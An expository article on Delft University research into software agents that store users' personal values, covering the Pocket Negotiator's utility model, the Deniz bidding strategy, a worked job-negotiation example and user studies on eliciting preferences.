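# Personal values in behaviour-support and negotiation agents: the Delft research

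## Personal values and the agents that use them

Since 2008, Catholijn Jonker and fellow computer scientists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have built software agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with some independence, such as proposing a route or an offer. These agents store an explicit record of one person's values and use it to advise that person or act for them. A personal value is something a person finds important in life, such as safety or independence, and uses to make and judge choices. One branch of the work concerns negotiation. A negotiation support system advises a human negotiator, who makes the decisions, while a negotiation agent makes and accepts offers itself. The other branch concerns behaviour support agents, which help people do what they have said they want to do, such as exercise or travel alone.

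Suppose a blind man who walks with a white cane has two small children and a job offer from a firm across the city. He has two agents on his phone, a travel assistant and a negotiation adviser. The travel assistant has found two routes to the firm's office. The quicker one ends at a tram crossing without traffic lights. The other takes a quarter of an hour longer and has lights at every crossing. Distance alone can't determine which route to recommend. The negotiation adviser has a similar problem with the man's contract. He would like a four-day week and the firm wants five, so the adviser needs some measure of how much salary he would give up for the free day to propose a sensible counter-offer.

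Both agents resemble systems that researchers have built, at least in part. *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that asks visually impaired travellers about their routes and values, as groundwork for a navigation aid. *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator* (Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) describes a working negotiation support system whose most developed scenarios are job contracts and real estate. In the job scenario, a new employee can indicate that family life matters to him and tick the parts of the contract that are relevant to it. In the paper's example, he ticks salary, because children cost money; hours, because a parent at work cannot look after them; working from home; and a permanent contract, for security.

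So a single value can favour conflicting terms in one contract, since fewer hours usually mean less pay. Even if the adviser knows that the man cares about his family, it can't tell what to trade until he indicates how heavily family life weighs on each part of the contract. But knowing why he wants a four-day week is still useful. If the firm refuses it, two days of work at home might serve much of the same purpose, and an adviser that had stored only "wants four days" would have no grounds for suggesting that.

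### Values, goals, preferences, desires and norms

Everyday speech and some of the papers don't distinguish between these five concepts. A value is the most general of them. *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) builds on values because they apply across many situations and stay fairly stable over time. An action promotes a value by serving it and demotes a value by harming it. In the paper's example, cycling promotes health and sustainability, but in snow it does less for health and just as much for sustainability. The right advice may therefore change even though the cyclist's values stay the same.

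A goal is something a person wants to bring about, such as reaching the office by nine or travelling to work without a companion by the summer. A preference ranks particular options, such as one route over another, or working four days at a lower salary over five at a higher one. Jonker and colleagues hold that people typically do not know their preferences and have to work them out by engaging with the topic. If they are right, a system that asks for preferences also helps form them, so the order and wording of its questions matter.

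A present desire is what someone wants at this moment. On a wet morning the man may want the quick route, whatever he calmly decided the previous evening. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the conflict between current desires and long-term goals or values as one of the reasons for having a support agent. The agent can help a person hold to their values when they want something else at that moment.

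A norm is a rule about what someone should or should not do in given circumstances. "Cross only where there are traffic lights" is a norm that the man might set for himself. Berka and colleagues report that some visually impaired people keep to that rule and that others never cross a street that has trams. Other people can also set norms for him; his sister may insist on a message whenever he leaves his usual route. Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, view norms as "concretized values", and the phrase fits both rules, since each turns a concern for safety into an instruction. Norms are harder to distinguish from preferences. Tielman and colleagues concede that the norms in their own system amount to personal preferences about one's own behaviour. In practice, such a norm differs from other preferences in that it names an action, the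 circumstances, and whether the person must, may or must not do it.

The best-known account of which values people have comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in a circle of opposing groups. *Basic human values and safety in geriatric organizations* places openness to change (stimulation and self-direction) opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism lies between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) maintains that people everywhere experience conflict between the opposing groups. In this scheme, the blind traveller's concern for safety falls under security, and the concern for independence falls under self-direction.

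Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports results from 82 countries in which the average priorities of most societies follow a similar order, while individuals differ substantially. The individual differences matter more for an agent that serves one person, because a designer who gave every user the average ranking would be wrong about many of them.

The Delft researchers borrow from this theory rather loosely. Tielman and colleagues cite Schwartz for the stability of values, but their method does not depend on his ten values. In their second study, Berka and colleagues offered travellers a list of seven: comfort, health, independence, safety, socializing, time-management and wealth. Time-management has no obvious place on Schwartz's circle. The travel model also differs more deeply from Schwartz's, in which one act cannot promote opposing values at once,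 as *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* explains. In the travel model, an action can promote any combination of values. This looser rule seems better for the purpose, because a route with lights at every crossing may be what allows a blind man to travel alone, serving both his safety and his independence.

### What a user model contains

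A user model is an agent's record of its user. Chen and colleagues define it as a representation of any properties of the user that may be relevant to the support, including values, preferences, needs and habits of thought or behaviour. The model of Berka and colleagues would represent the journey to the office as a tree, with the journey at the top. The next level would contain the ways of making it, by tram or on foot, and the level below would contain the parts of each, such as buying a ticket or crossing a street. The model also records which values these activities promote or demote, and where the traveller needs assistance.

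Berka and colleagues call this a Semantic User Model because it states both its concepts and the relations between them. These relations make explanation possible. A navigation aid with such a model could advise a right turn and explain that this route has fewer crossings and is therefore safer. The traveller can then dispute a particular link. He might reply that he is bothered by roadworks rather than crossings, which makes it clear which part of the model to correct.

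The usual alternative is to predict preferences from behavioural data. A system records the routes a person has taken, or the offers they have accepted, and estimates what they will choose next. This spares the user a long series of questions. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, allow that data may supply part of a user model, such as current habits, and present their own approach as complementary. They object that data describe the past, while someone who wants support usually wants to do something different in future. The objection has some force for blind travellers, many of whom keep to familiar routes although they would like to use others, a wish that a record of their trips cannot show. Researchers disagree about how far behaviour can reveal values.

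The form of the model and the source of its content are separate choices. The form can be readable concepts with stated relations, or numerical patterns that few users could interpret. The Delft work mostly combines a readable form with elicitation, which means getting the content by asking the user. The two don't have to go together, and the Pocket Negotiator departs from this combination when modelling the opponent. The user enters his own interests and weights, along with his beliefs about the opponent, and the program then revises the opponent's profile by counting patterns in the opponent's bids. Asking the opponent would hardly work, since a negotiator has good reason to keep his priorities to himself.

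Explicit values in a user model also differ from an older way of taking values into account, in which designers study the values of future users and shape the product accordingly during design. Jonker and colleagues used one such approach, value-sensitive design, to develop the screens on which the Pocket Negotiator asks about preferences. A study among young ICT specialists gave them the interests that people in job negotiations most often have. If they had relied on that study alone, every user would have received the priorities of young ICT specialists. In the running program, however, each user can add or remove interests and set their relative importance with sliders. The values are then data the program uses in its calculations, and they can differ between users.

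Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue for this second step using the example of geofencing, which uses satellite positioning to raise an alarm when a child or a person with dementia leaves a set area. For safety, the designers fixed a rule in the software that notifies the parent whenever the child leaves. The alarm goes off even when the other parent has come home early and taken the child to the shops. A system that also stored the reason for the rule could recognise that the child is safe and hold back the message.

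### The researchers and their projects

The negotiation work began with *The Pocket Negotiator, synergy between man and machine* (Jonker, 2007), a grant application to Vici, a Dutch funding scheme for established researchers. Jonker proposed dividing the work between human and machine according to their strengths. The machine would search the many possible deals and advise on bids, while the human would supply background knowledge and deal with the opponent. She thought it impossible to automate the whole process, partly because people are not always aware of their own interests. Five years later, *Negotiating Agents* (Jonker, Hindriks and colleagues, 2012) still described an agent that "assists (not supplants)" its user, although automated negotiators could by then reach better deals than people where the issues and options were well understood.

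Hindriks and Jonker (2008) presented an early account of the Pocket Negotiator, *Creating human machine synergy in negotiation support systems towards the pocket negotiator*, at a conference in Delft. TU Delft's *Pocket Negotiator* page lists the project's four parts and the people responsible for each. Wietske Visser wrote a doctoral thesis on qualitative models of preferences, Alina Huldtgren (who then published as Alina Pommeranz) on the interaction between user and system, and Tim Baarslag on bidding strategies. Joost Broekens worked on emotion. Reyhan Aydoğan joined later as a postdoctoral researcher. The work continued, and fifteen years after the first paper Aydoğan and Jonker (2023) reported on it in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*.

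The work on behaviour support grew mainly out of a second project, CoreSAEP, which Birna van Riemsdijk led with a Vidi grant from the Dutch research council NWO. SAEP stands for "socially adaptive electronic partner". According to TU Delft, the project aimed to create software that supports people in daily life without requiring them to adapt how they live to it. TU Delft's *People* page says that Jonker concentrated on how laypeople model their values and daily behaviour, Myrthe Tielman on how an agent can turn this knowledge into useful support, and Ilir Kola on the user's social and physical surroundings. Malte Kliess worked with them on formal logics of daily activities. The titles in TU Delft's *Publications* list cover habits in 2016, hierarchies of actions in 2017, norms in 2018 and, by 2020, methods for making values easier to elicit.

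The study of blind travellers belongs to the same programme and was a collaboration with the Czech Technical University in Prague. By the time it appeared, van Riemsdijk had moved to the University of Twente, and Jonker had long held a position at Leiden University alongside her chair in Delft. Pei-Yu Chen in Delft and Dirk Heylen in Twente joined them to work on conversations that repair a user model.

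### Match, authority and acceptance

These agents depend on a model that matches the person. The researchers call failures here misalignment, but they use the word in two senses. Berka and colleagues mean a misunderstanding in conversation. For instance, their program asks which values an activity promotes or demotes, and a traveller answers with something like "fear", which they count as something to avoid rather than a value. In both of their 2023 papers, Chen and colleagues mean support that does not fit what the user needs or wants. Their example is John, who gave his agent an exercise schedule, has since grown tired of it and still receives the old reminders. The agent did not misunderstand John, but his wishes have changed. A misunderstanding can also lead to unsuitable support later, by putting a false entry into the model. Support can also fit by luck. In one scenario from the focus-group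 study by Chen and colleagues, an agent recommends cycling to work for the sake of health to a user who cycles for the sake of the environment. The advice suits him only as long as the healthy choice is also the one that is better for the environment.

Even a perfect model leaves open who decides when agent and user disagree. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is morally difficult to decide whether an agent should follow what the user wants now or what the user needs in the long term, and they look for the answer in a conversation between the two. *AI Alignment Dialogues* sets aside what would be morally right for the user and concentrates on what the user tells the agent. This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because a user can tell the agent conflicting things. Our traveller told his assistant in January that safety comes first, but this morning he told it to take him the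 quick way. If the assistant holds him to January's instruction against his will, it comes close to paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. But an assistant that always gives way seems to serve little purpose. His sister's rule about messages also raises the question of how much say she should have.

People also have to be willing to use the agent and to follow it. This willingness, called acceptance, is different from finding the agent usable or pleasant and has to be measured separately. Before building the Pocket Negotiator, Jonker and colleagues surveyed potential users and found that the intention to use such a system depended on the situation and on what people believed others would think of it. The job applicant may well expect a better contract with the agent's help and still not want to consult his phone in front of his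 future employer.

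## The Pocket Negotiator: turning preferences into bidding advice (2008–2023)

Negotiators often miss deals that would suit both sides better. In her application for the project's funding, Jonker cited the negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson, according to whom fewer than 4 per cent of managers reach a win-win outcome in tests. Even when both sides wanted the same thing, they failed to notice it half the time. Jonker thought that training and better preparation would help with most of the causes. They do less about satisficing, which means settling for a deal that seems good enough because nobody can work through all the others. Jonker and Aydoğan (2021), in *Deniz*, describe a job contract with only six issues that allows 540 possible deals.

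A computer can compare 540 deals almost instantly, but someone first has to decide what the six issues are and how much each one matters. Jonker doubted full automation partly because this step requires general knowledge of the world, and the two parties often have to talk before they discover what they could negotiate about. Emotions were another reason. A computer stays calm when an employer loses his temper, but Jonker thought only a person could interpret the outburst in context. Her proposal included advice on coping with such moments. According to TU Delft, that part of the project led to a training tool for job interviews and to the AffectButton, which lets people report how they feel.

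Jonker planned for the user and the machine to build models of the subject under negotiation, the user and the opponent together. She wanted these models to resemble the way people think. She objected that existing systems relied almost entirely on numbers and that people found such models hard to relate to. Her team's program still uses numbers, because almost all existing bidding strategies require them. As a compromise, the user first reflects on his interests, and the program then translates his answers into numbers.

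### Preparation: from interests to weights

The Pocket Negotiator divides a negotiation into preparation, exploration, bidding and closing. In the preparation phase, the user chooses a domain, a ready-made description of one kind of negotiation. It contains the issues, the options for each issue, the interests that people usually have and a typical profile for each role, such as employer or employee. Writing a new domain takes a good understanding of the underlying mathematics, so laypeople depend on domains that experts have prepared. The user also indicates how many rounds he expects, then describes how competitive, cooperative and experienced each party is and how badly it needs a deal.

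Next come the interests. Once the user has weighted them and ticked the issues that each one affects, he uses more sliders to indicate how strong each effect is. From these settings the program derives a utility function, a formula that gives every possible deal a score:

U(b) = w₁u₁(b₁) + w₂u₂(b₂) + … + wₘuₘ(bₘ)

Here b is a bid, a complete proposal with one option for each of the m issues, and b₁ is its option for the first issue. The score u₁(b₁) measures how good that option is for the user, from 0 to 1. The weight w₁ measures how much the first issue matters to the user compared with the others, and the weights add up to 1. U(b) is the utility of the whole bid, also between 0 and 1.

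The formula is additive, so an issue's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Two days of work at home add the same amount whether a parent works four days a week or five, although a parent who works four may need them less. Jonker and colleagues call this independence a common assumption in *Negotiating Agents*, and it makes the calculations much easier. It also means that a large enough gain on one issue can always make up for a loss on another.

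The user's values enter through the weights. For each issue i, the program calculates

wᵢ = v₁s₁ᵢ + v₂s₂ᵢ + … + vₖsₖᵢ

where v₁ is the importance of the first of the user's k interests and s₁ᵢ is the share of that interest that depends on issue i. If family life has an importance of 0.8 and half of it depends on the length of the working week, family life adds 0.4 to the weight of the working week. An option may also serve one interest better than another, in which case the program averages its scores in proportion to these contributions.

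Jonker and colleagues prove, by changing the order of addition, that a bid has the same utility whether the program adds it up interest by interest or issue by issue. The program can therefore use standard bidding strategies, which work with issues. But these strategies receive only the weights and scores, not the values behind them. A father who wants a four-day week to look after his children could have the same weights as a cellist who wants it for rehearsals, and both would get the same advice. The program also could not suggest that the father ask for a place in the firm's nursery unless childcare was already one of the issues in the domain. The user can still revise the interests, but the program makes no further use of them when it searches for a bid.

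### Exploration: the other side's profile

In the exploration phase, the two parties talk without making offers. The program then prompts the user to correct his own profile and fill in one for his opponent. For the opponent, he can start with the domain's typical profile and change it after a first meeting. For instance, an employer who complains about a tight budget probably gives salary a high weight.

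The opponent's later bids provide more evidence. Besides the counting method of the later program, Jonker and colleagues describe a method in *Negotiating Agents* that uses Bayes's rule, which revises the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The program starts with many possible profiles of the opponent. It assumes that he opens with the bid he likes best and then gradually concedes, so it can predict roughly how much each of his bids should be worth to him. Profiles that fit these predictions become more probable. An opponent who doesn't concede in this way will mislead the program, and there is little evidence to correct it, because people typically make between 5 and 30 moves before they agree and a single bid reveals very little.

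### Bidding and closing

With a profile for each side, the program can estimate which bids are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other bid is better for one side and at least as good for the other. Together these bids form the Pareto frontier, which is only an estimate here because the opponent's profile is also an estimate. Efficient bids are not necessarily fair, since a contract that gives the employer everything he wants can also be efficient.

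The program plots the possible deals with the user's utility on one axis and the opponent's on the other. The user can compose a bid issue by issue, click on a point of the frontier, or press a button for a suggestion. Two bars show how good the bid is for each side. The user makes the offer to the opponent in person and enters the reply in the program.

The suggestions come from a bidding strategy, by default Deniz, which Jonker and Aydoğan designed for negotiations with few rounds. Programs that negotiate with each other can exchange thousands of bids in a few minutes and learn from them. People exchange far fewer. Experts told Jonker and Aydoğan to expect about three rounds in the United States and about twenty in North Africa.

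Deniz opens with the best bid for its own side, then sets a target utility for each round, which falls as the expected end of the negotiation approaches. The method for choosing the target comes from *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* by Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues (2015), who designed it to compromise over time and aim for fair, win-win outcomes. Deniz finds the efficient bid closest to the target and treats its utility as the least it will accept in that round. It then collects all bids that are worth at least that much to the user but less than the user's previous bid, and that are no worse for the opponent than that bid. From these, it selects the one that differs from the opponent's latest offer on the fewest issues, and breaks ties at random.

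An opponent could exploit a strategy that conceded in every round, so Deniz reacts to what the opponent does. If the opponent makes a cooperative move and then takes something back, Deniz makes no concession in that round. If the opponent keeps doing this, Deniz takes something back as well. Deniz also recommends accepting an offer if it is worth at least a minimum amount and at least as much as the bid Deniz would make next. The user can ignore this recommendation. Once the parties agree, the closing screen summarises the contract, which the user can print or email.

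### A job negotiation with a wrong weight

In an invented example, a father with a job offer still has to settle three issues with the firm: his monthly salary, the length of his working week, and whether he may work at home two days a week. For him, salaries of €3,000, €3,500 and €4,000 score 0, 0.5 and 1. A four-day week scores 1 and a five-day week 0, while two days at home score 1 and none 0. The firm's scores are the reverse.

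His interests are family life, with an importance of 0.8, and wealth, with 0.2. A quarter of family life depends on salary, half on the working week and a quarter on the days at home. Wealth depends entirely on salary. Salary therefore has a weight of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, the working week 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the days at home 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. We will assume he has correctly estimated the firm's weights, which are 0.5 for salary, 0.2 for the working week and 0.3 for the days at home.

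A contract with €3,500, four days and no work at home then has a utility of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60 for the father and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55 for the firm. The table gives the results for all twelve contracts, and an asterisk marks those that are efficient under the father's weights in that column.

| Salary | Working week | Days at home | Father, correct weights | Father, misstated weights | Firm |
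|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 4 days | 2 | 1.00* | 1.00* | 0.00 |
| €4,000 | 4 days | 0 | 0.80* | 0.90* | 0.30 |
| €4,000 | 5 days | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| €4,000 | 5 days | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70* | 0.50 |
| €3,500 | 4 days | 2 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| €3,500 | 4 days | 0 | 0.60* | 0.55* | 0.55 |
| €3,500 | 5 days | 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| €3,500 | 5 days | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35* | 0.75 |
| €3,000 | 4 days | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
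| €3,000 | 4 days | 0 | 0.40* | 0.20* | 0.80 |
| €3,000 | 5 days | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| €3,000 | 5 days | 0 | 0.00* | 0.00* | 1.00 |

The father has just asked for €4,000 and four days, all in the office. The firm has replied with €3,500 and five days, also in the office. Deniz now has a target of 0.65. The closest efficient contract, worth 0.60 to the father, offers €3,500 and four days, with no work at home. The only other contract that meets Deniz's conditions, also worth 0.60, offers €3,000 and four days, with two days at home. Deniz suggests the first because it differs from the firm's offer only in the length of the week.

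Now suppose the father has misstated the importance of family life as 0.4, perhaps because he didn't move the slider. Wealth then gets 0.6, and all three issue weights change, to 0.7 for salary, 0.2 for the working week and 0.1 for the days at home. The efficient contract closest to the target now offers €4,000, five days and no work at home. No other contract meets the conditions, so Deniz suggests it.

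The screen shows a utility of 0.70 for this contract, but with the father's correct weights it is 0.40. He would lose 0.20 compared with the first suggestion, as much as he would lose from a pay cut of €500 a month. The firm would also lose, getting 0.50 instead of 0.55. Nothing on the screen would show that the program has recommended a deal that is worse for both sides. The advice on when to stop negotiating would also be wrong. If the firm itself offered €4,000 for five days in the office, Deniz would recommend accepting, whereas with the correct weights it would hold out for 0.60.

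How much harm an error does depends on the stage of the negotiation. With a target of 0.60, the misstated weights would have left Deniz choosing at random between the good contract and the bad one. A tie can also lead to a poor suggestion when the weights are correct. If the firm had offered €3,000 rather than €3,500, both contracts worth 0.60 to the father would have differed from its offer on two issues. Deniz could then have suggested the one that is worse for the firm and no better for the father. Aydoğan and Jonker describe Deniz as making Pareto-optimal bids, but the published procedure doesn't quite guarantee this, because its last step searches all bids, not just the efficient ones.

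### What 80 students gained from the advice

In an early experiment, Jonker and colleagues gave half of the participants the full program and the other half a version without support. They report that the supported participants did at least as well as the others in most cases, but give no figures. Aydoğan and Jonker later ran a more thorough experiment. It covered only the analysis of offers, which they call economic support in *A Survey of Decision Support Mechanisms for Negotiation*, and left out behavioural support, which concerns how the parties deal with each other.

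Eighty students played a job applicant in two negotiations, once with the program's support and once without. Deniz played the employer both times. About half of the students had support in the first negotiation and the rest in the second, so that practice would not favour one condition. The support consisted of the graph, the two bars and the suggestions, which also came from Deniz. Without it, students could only enter their offers. Aydoğan and Jonker measured the utility of each student's final contract and counted the efficient bids and the clicks.

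The students were studying computer science, business or industrial engineering. The computer science students had attended one lecture on negotiation, and the business students had taken a whole course on it. Both groups also saw a ten-minute demonstration of the program and practised with it for 15 minutes. The industrial engineering students had neither a lecture nor an introduction to the program.

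| Group | Students | Mean utility without support | Mean utility with support | Better with support | Worse with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24 | 0.438 | 0.515 | 19 | 2 |
| Industrial engineering | 22 | 0.421 | 0.440 | 10 | 8 |
| Business administration | 34 | 0.544 | 0.565 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 80 | 0.478 | 0.516 | 45 | 18 |

Across all students, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). Within the separate groups, however, only the computer scientists improved significantly, and they account for much of the overall effect. The business students did better without support than either of the other groups with it. A course in negotiation may therefore help more than the program, although the groups also differed in other ways.

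In the job scenario that Jonker and Aydoğan print in full, €500 of salary adds 0.06 to the applicant's utility. The experiment seems to have used the same weights, since the issues have the same order of importance in both. If so, the average gain of 0.038 from the program was worth a little over €300 of salary.

The program had a clearer effect on the bids themselves. Students made an average of 5.9 efficient bids with support and about 2.4 without, in negotiations of roughly ten rounds. The graph probably explains much of this, because every point they could click on was efficient. They clicked on the graph an average of 6.7 times, often just to explore.

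The students made less use of the suggestions. They asked for 2.2 on average, and 30 of the 80 never asked for any. Nobody followed the advice throughout. A student who had done so would have scored 0.58, which is what Deniz gets against a copy of itself. The average with support was well below that. But it was possible to do better than the advice. Sixteen students reached at least 0.58 with support and twelve without it, nearly all of them business students.

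Some students asked for a suggestion and then changed it. Aydoğan and Jonker suspect that these students wanted to concede more than the suggested bids did. They had tried to avoid this problem with Deniz, because in their experience people reject advice from an agent that hardly concedes.

The nine students who used neither the graph nor the suggestion button averaged 0.42, and the others averaged 0.53. This doesn't establish that using these features helped, since the students chose what to use and the nine may have made less effort. Students who used only the graph did not differ significantly from those who used only the suggestions. Aydoğan and Jonker recommend that future systems offer advice without waiting for a request. That may be sensible, but their experiment gives it little support, because they could not separately measure the effect of the bars and the other displays that were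 always visible.

They also conclude that the program reduces mental fatigue. Students who negotiated first without the program and then with it did better the second time, while those who used it only in the first negotiation did worse on average in the second. Fatigue could explain the decline, but these students may also have missed the tools they had just learned to use. The experiment did not measure fatigue directly.

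Some familiarity with the task seems to matter. Among the industrial engineers, those who used the program in their first negotiation averaged only 0.375 with support, against 0.506 for those who had already negotiated once without it. This evidence is weak, because each half had only eleven students. Users' impressions are evidently a poor guide to whether the program helped them. The engineers gave it the highest rating for improving their outcomes, 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 7, though their results hardly changed, while the computer scientists, who gained the most, gave it 4.5.

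### Assigned preferences

Aydoğan and Jonker had each student negotiate for the same fictional applicant, who was ambitious and had two children. They gave the students the applicant's full preferences, including how important each issue was, and the employer's true preferences. The program used these profiles to give advice and then to score the results. Because the user model was correct by design, the experiment tested whether the program helps people search for a good deal once it has accurate preferences.

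The experiment could not test whether people can supply those numbers, because no student had to turn family life or ambition into weights. The father in the invented example went wrong at that step. A similar experiment in which people stated their own preferences would need an independent check on the result. If the program scored their contracts with the weights they had entered, the father's bad contract would count as a success at 0.70. The experiment also did not test what happens when the employer's profile is incomplete or wrong, as it usually is outside the laboratory. Aydoğan and Jonker propose to study this.

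Even the assigned weights don't fit the assigned story very well. The applicant has to look after his newborn son on Mondays and Fridays, when his partner works. Yet in the scenario Jonker and Aydoğan print, two days of work at home are worth only 0.06 more than none, about the same as €500 of salary. When Deniz negotiates with itself, it agrees on a permanent full-time job at €3,000 with no days at home, the contract that earns 0.58. A student who took the story seriously and gave up a lot of salary to be at home on those two days would have counted as a poor negotiator.

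## Asking negotiators what they value, and whether people would use such a system (2009–2014)

Real users have to supply their own preferences, unlike the students in the bidding experiment. Alina Pommeranz, who studied this step for the Pocket Negotiator project, doubted that most people have their preferences ready. *Designing Human-Centered Systems for Reflective Decision Making* (Pommeranz, 2012) draws on psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, using whatever comes to mind, such as an earlier experience or a figure someone has just mentioned.

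In one experiment she cites, as people worked towards a choice, they came to care more about the strengths of the option they eventually chose and less about those of the others. In another, people gave the most important feature more weight when choosing between two options than when adjusting one to make it as good as the other. A job applicant might therefore seem to care more about salary if a program asks him to choose between two contracts than if it asks how much extra pay would make up for working on Fridays.

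This makes it harder to say when a user model is wrong. The father in the invented job negotiation had correct weights, and the program had the wrong ones because he hadn't moved a slider. If Pommeranz is right, many applicants have no correct setting in mind when they first see the slider. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012) point out in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* that numbers add another difficulty. Most people can say they want more days off, but few could say they like 30 days exactly 2.5 times as much as 28.

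### Holidays, songs and famous people

Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008) first reported an experiment that compared several ways of entering preferences. The 32 participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, described what they wanted from a holiday. The options were three locations, three kinds of accommodation and three types of holiday, which made 27 combinations. After each of eight tasks, participants rated how much effort it took and how much they liked it.

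Participants found ordering all 27 holidays the most tiring task and liked it least. They preferred to order or rate separate features, such as "Alps" or "camping". In another task, they started from a random holiday and changed one feature at a time until they reached their favourite, then continued to their least favourite. They found this less intuitive than ordering the features, and it took more effort (3.0 against 2.0 on a seven-point scale).

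But only this task showed that, for about a third of the participants, the best and the worst holiday had a feature in common. Someone might love camping by the Mediterranean and dread camping in Scandinavia, for example. The Pocket Negotiator's additive formula can't represent such a preference, because it gives camping the same score everywhere. Pommeranz concludes that describing each feature separately doesn't suit everyone. She may be right, but some of these participants may not have cared about the shared feature, or may have stopped looking before they reached their least favourite holiday.

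The experiment also included the AffectButton, a cartoon face whose expression changes as the user moves the mouse over it. It records pleasure, arousal and dominance, the last of which distinguishes anger from fear. Participants needed more effort to rate holidays with the face than with an ordinary scale, but liked both methods about equally. When the program ranked the holidays using the face ratings, participants thought the result matched their preferences less well. The program had added the three dimensions into a single number, which lost the extra information participants had supplied, so an angry face counted exactly as much as a pleasantly surprised one. Pommeranz acknowledges that this method was too simple.

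Her second experiment tested how much detail people volunteer. Online, 41 participants rated 30 songs and 30 pictures of famous people. They had to give a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neutral rating, and could then add stars, a face and finally a comment in their own words. They usually gave only the required rating. They gave more detail about things they owned or had a definite opinion on, and when they had an opinion, they continued as far as the face about 40 per cent of the time.

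People may respond differently to contracts than to songs, but the result points to a problem for a program that serves inexperienced negotiators. A first-time applicant may have no opinion on half the terms of his contract. If he behaves like these participants, he will say least about the terms on which the program most needs his input. Pommeranz recommends that programs let users give more detail when they want to, and avoid pressing them when they have no opinion.

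### Four ways to describe a job

For her third study, Pommeranz built four prototypes that helped people describe the job they wanted. Eight people tried each of them for about ten minutes, thinking aloud, and then discussed them with her.

| Prototype | What the user did | What participants liked | What gave them trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Chatted with a virtual job agent, played by a hidden person | It felt natural, and key words in a thought bubble hinted at what the agent had understood | The stored profile was unclear, and they couldn't compare jobs |
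| Sticky notes | Wrote wishes on notes and moved the important ones up | They could see which job offers fitted their wishes | The notes were hard to operate |
| Ready-made profile | Chose family, money, career or self-fulfilment, then corrected a list of preferences | It was a quick way to start | Most had trouble fitting themselves into one profile |
| Value chart | Chose three interests and adjusted their importance | Bars immediately showed how well each job served each interest | The chart had no link to the detailed ratings beside it |

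The conversation was the easiest way to enter a preference, but it left people unsure what the system had stored. The chart was better at showing the effects of their answers. For example, a user who made family life more important could watch the job offers rise or fall. Participants also liked a summary of their stored preferences, but wanted to see it while still adjusting them.

Afterwards the participants split into two groups and designed their own versions with paper, scissors and pens. Both groups wanted to see their interests, their preferences on particular terms and example jobs together. One group let the user begin anywhere, while the other began with the interests because these were more stable. Participants told Pommeranz that moving between the three views gave them more control over the profile. They were willing to spend time on this, but expected the program to fill in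 sensible defaults.

These are opinions about control and understanding, and nobody tested whether the participants could correctly describe what a prototype had stored or predict what it would recommend. The participants also entered the preferences of a fictional 35-year-old father who wanted to change jobs. This made their comments easier to compare, but they didn't construct preferences of their own, which was the process the study was about.

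The Pocket Negotiator's own tool for linking interests to issues came later. According to TU Delft's *Former Project Team* page, master's student Ulas Ulgen built it, and the project added it to its demonstration program in the summer of 2013.

### From a photograph to a value

Pommeranz thought that a program should ask about values before preferences, because values change less easily. She took this order from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney, who advised people to work out what matters to them before they look at their options. People who start with the options tend to settle quickly on a few and then look for reasons to justify the choice. In an experiment by other researchers, groups who began with their values felt more comfortable with their decisions and better informed, but found the task harder.

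Part of the difficulty is that values are abstract. A user can easily tick both "security" and "independence" on a list without learning what he would give up for either. What a value refers to also depends on the decision, and a bare list leaves out this context. In Keeney's example, money may be the aim when someone is deciding how to invest for retirement, but only a means when he is deciding how to live well once he has retired.

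Pommeranz asked a job coach and two life counsellors how they help clients with this problem. They start from something concrete. A client might choose a picture from a set of cards, describe it and explain the choice. The counsellor then asks what experience the picture brings to mind and why that experience matters, until the client arrives at a value. Other clients do better with a story, a painting or a comparison of themselves with an animal. Pommeranz had found in an earlier comparison of methods that people differ strongly in how they prefer to express their values.

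The counsellors also warned against correcting clients who seem to contradict themselves, since the two statements may make sense together to the client. This advice is hard to follow in a negotiation program. The Pocket Negotiator has to calculate a single set of weights before it can recommend anything, so it can't leave a contradiction unresolved for weeks as a counsellor can.

Pommeranz turned the counsellors' methods into a website called Reflections. Users could upload a photograph or write about something that had happened to them. They then noted what it showed, what important things it reminded them of and how they felt, and chose a matching value from a list. A mobile version let them do this where the experience took place, so they could think about work values at work. The website displayed each user's most frequently chosen values in the largest letters and used the top one to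 suggest job preferences.

Eleven people began a trial lasting one to four weeks, and eight finished it. Pommeranz asked them to use the website daily if they could, but nobody made more than seven entries. Half of those who finished found it helpful for thinking about their values. Only two agreed that being able to make entries on the move was important. The trial therefore offers little support for recording values on the spot, although people can start from a concrete experience without recording it immediately.

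Participants had the most trouble with the last step. The list contained eight "career anchors", such as autonomy, challenge and lifestyle, and they found it difficult to connect a private photograph with any of them. One said the values felt "forced upon me", and another said everything seemed to be lifestyle. The second comment shows a weakness in how the website measured importance. If people mostly upload pictures of their families and holidays, "lifestyle" will grow large on the screen because of what they photograph, and the website will recommend jobs to match.

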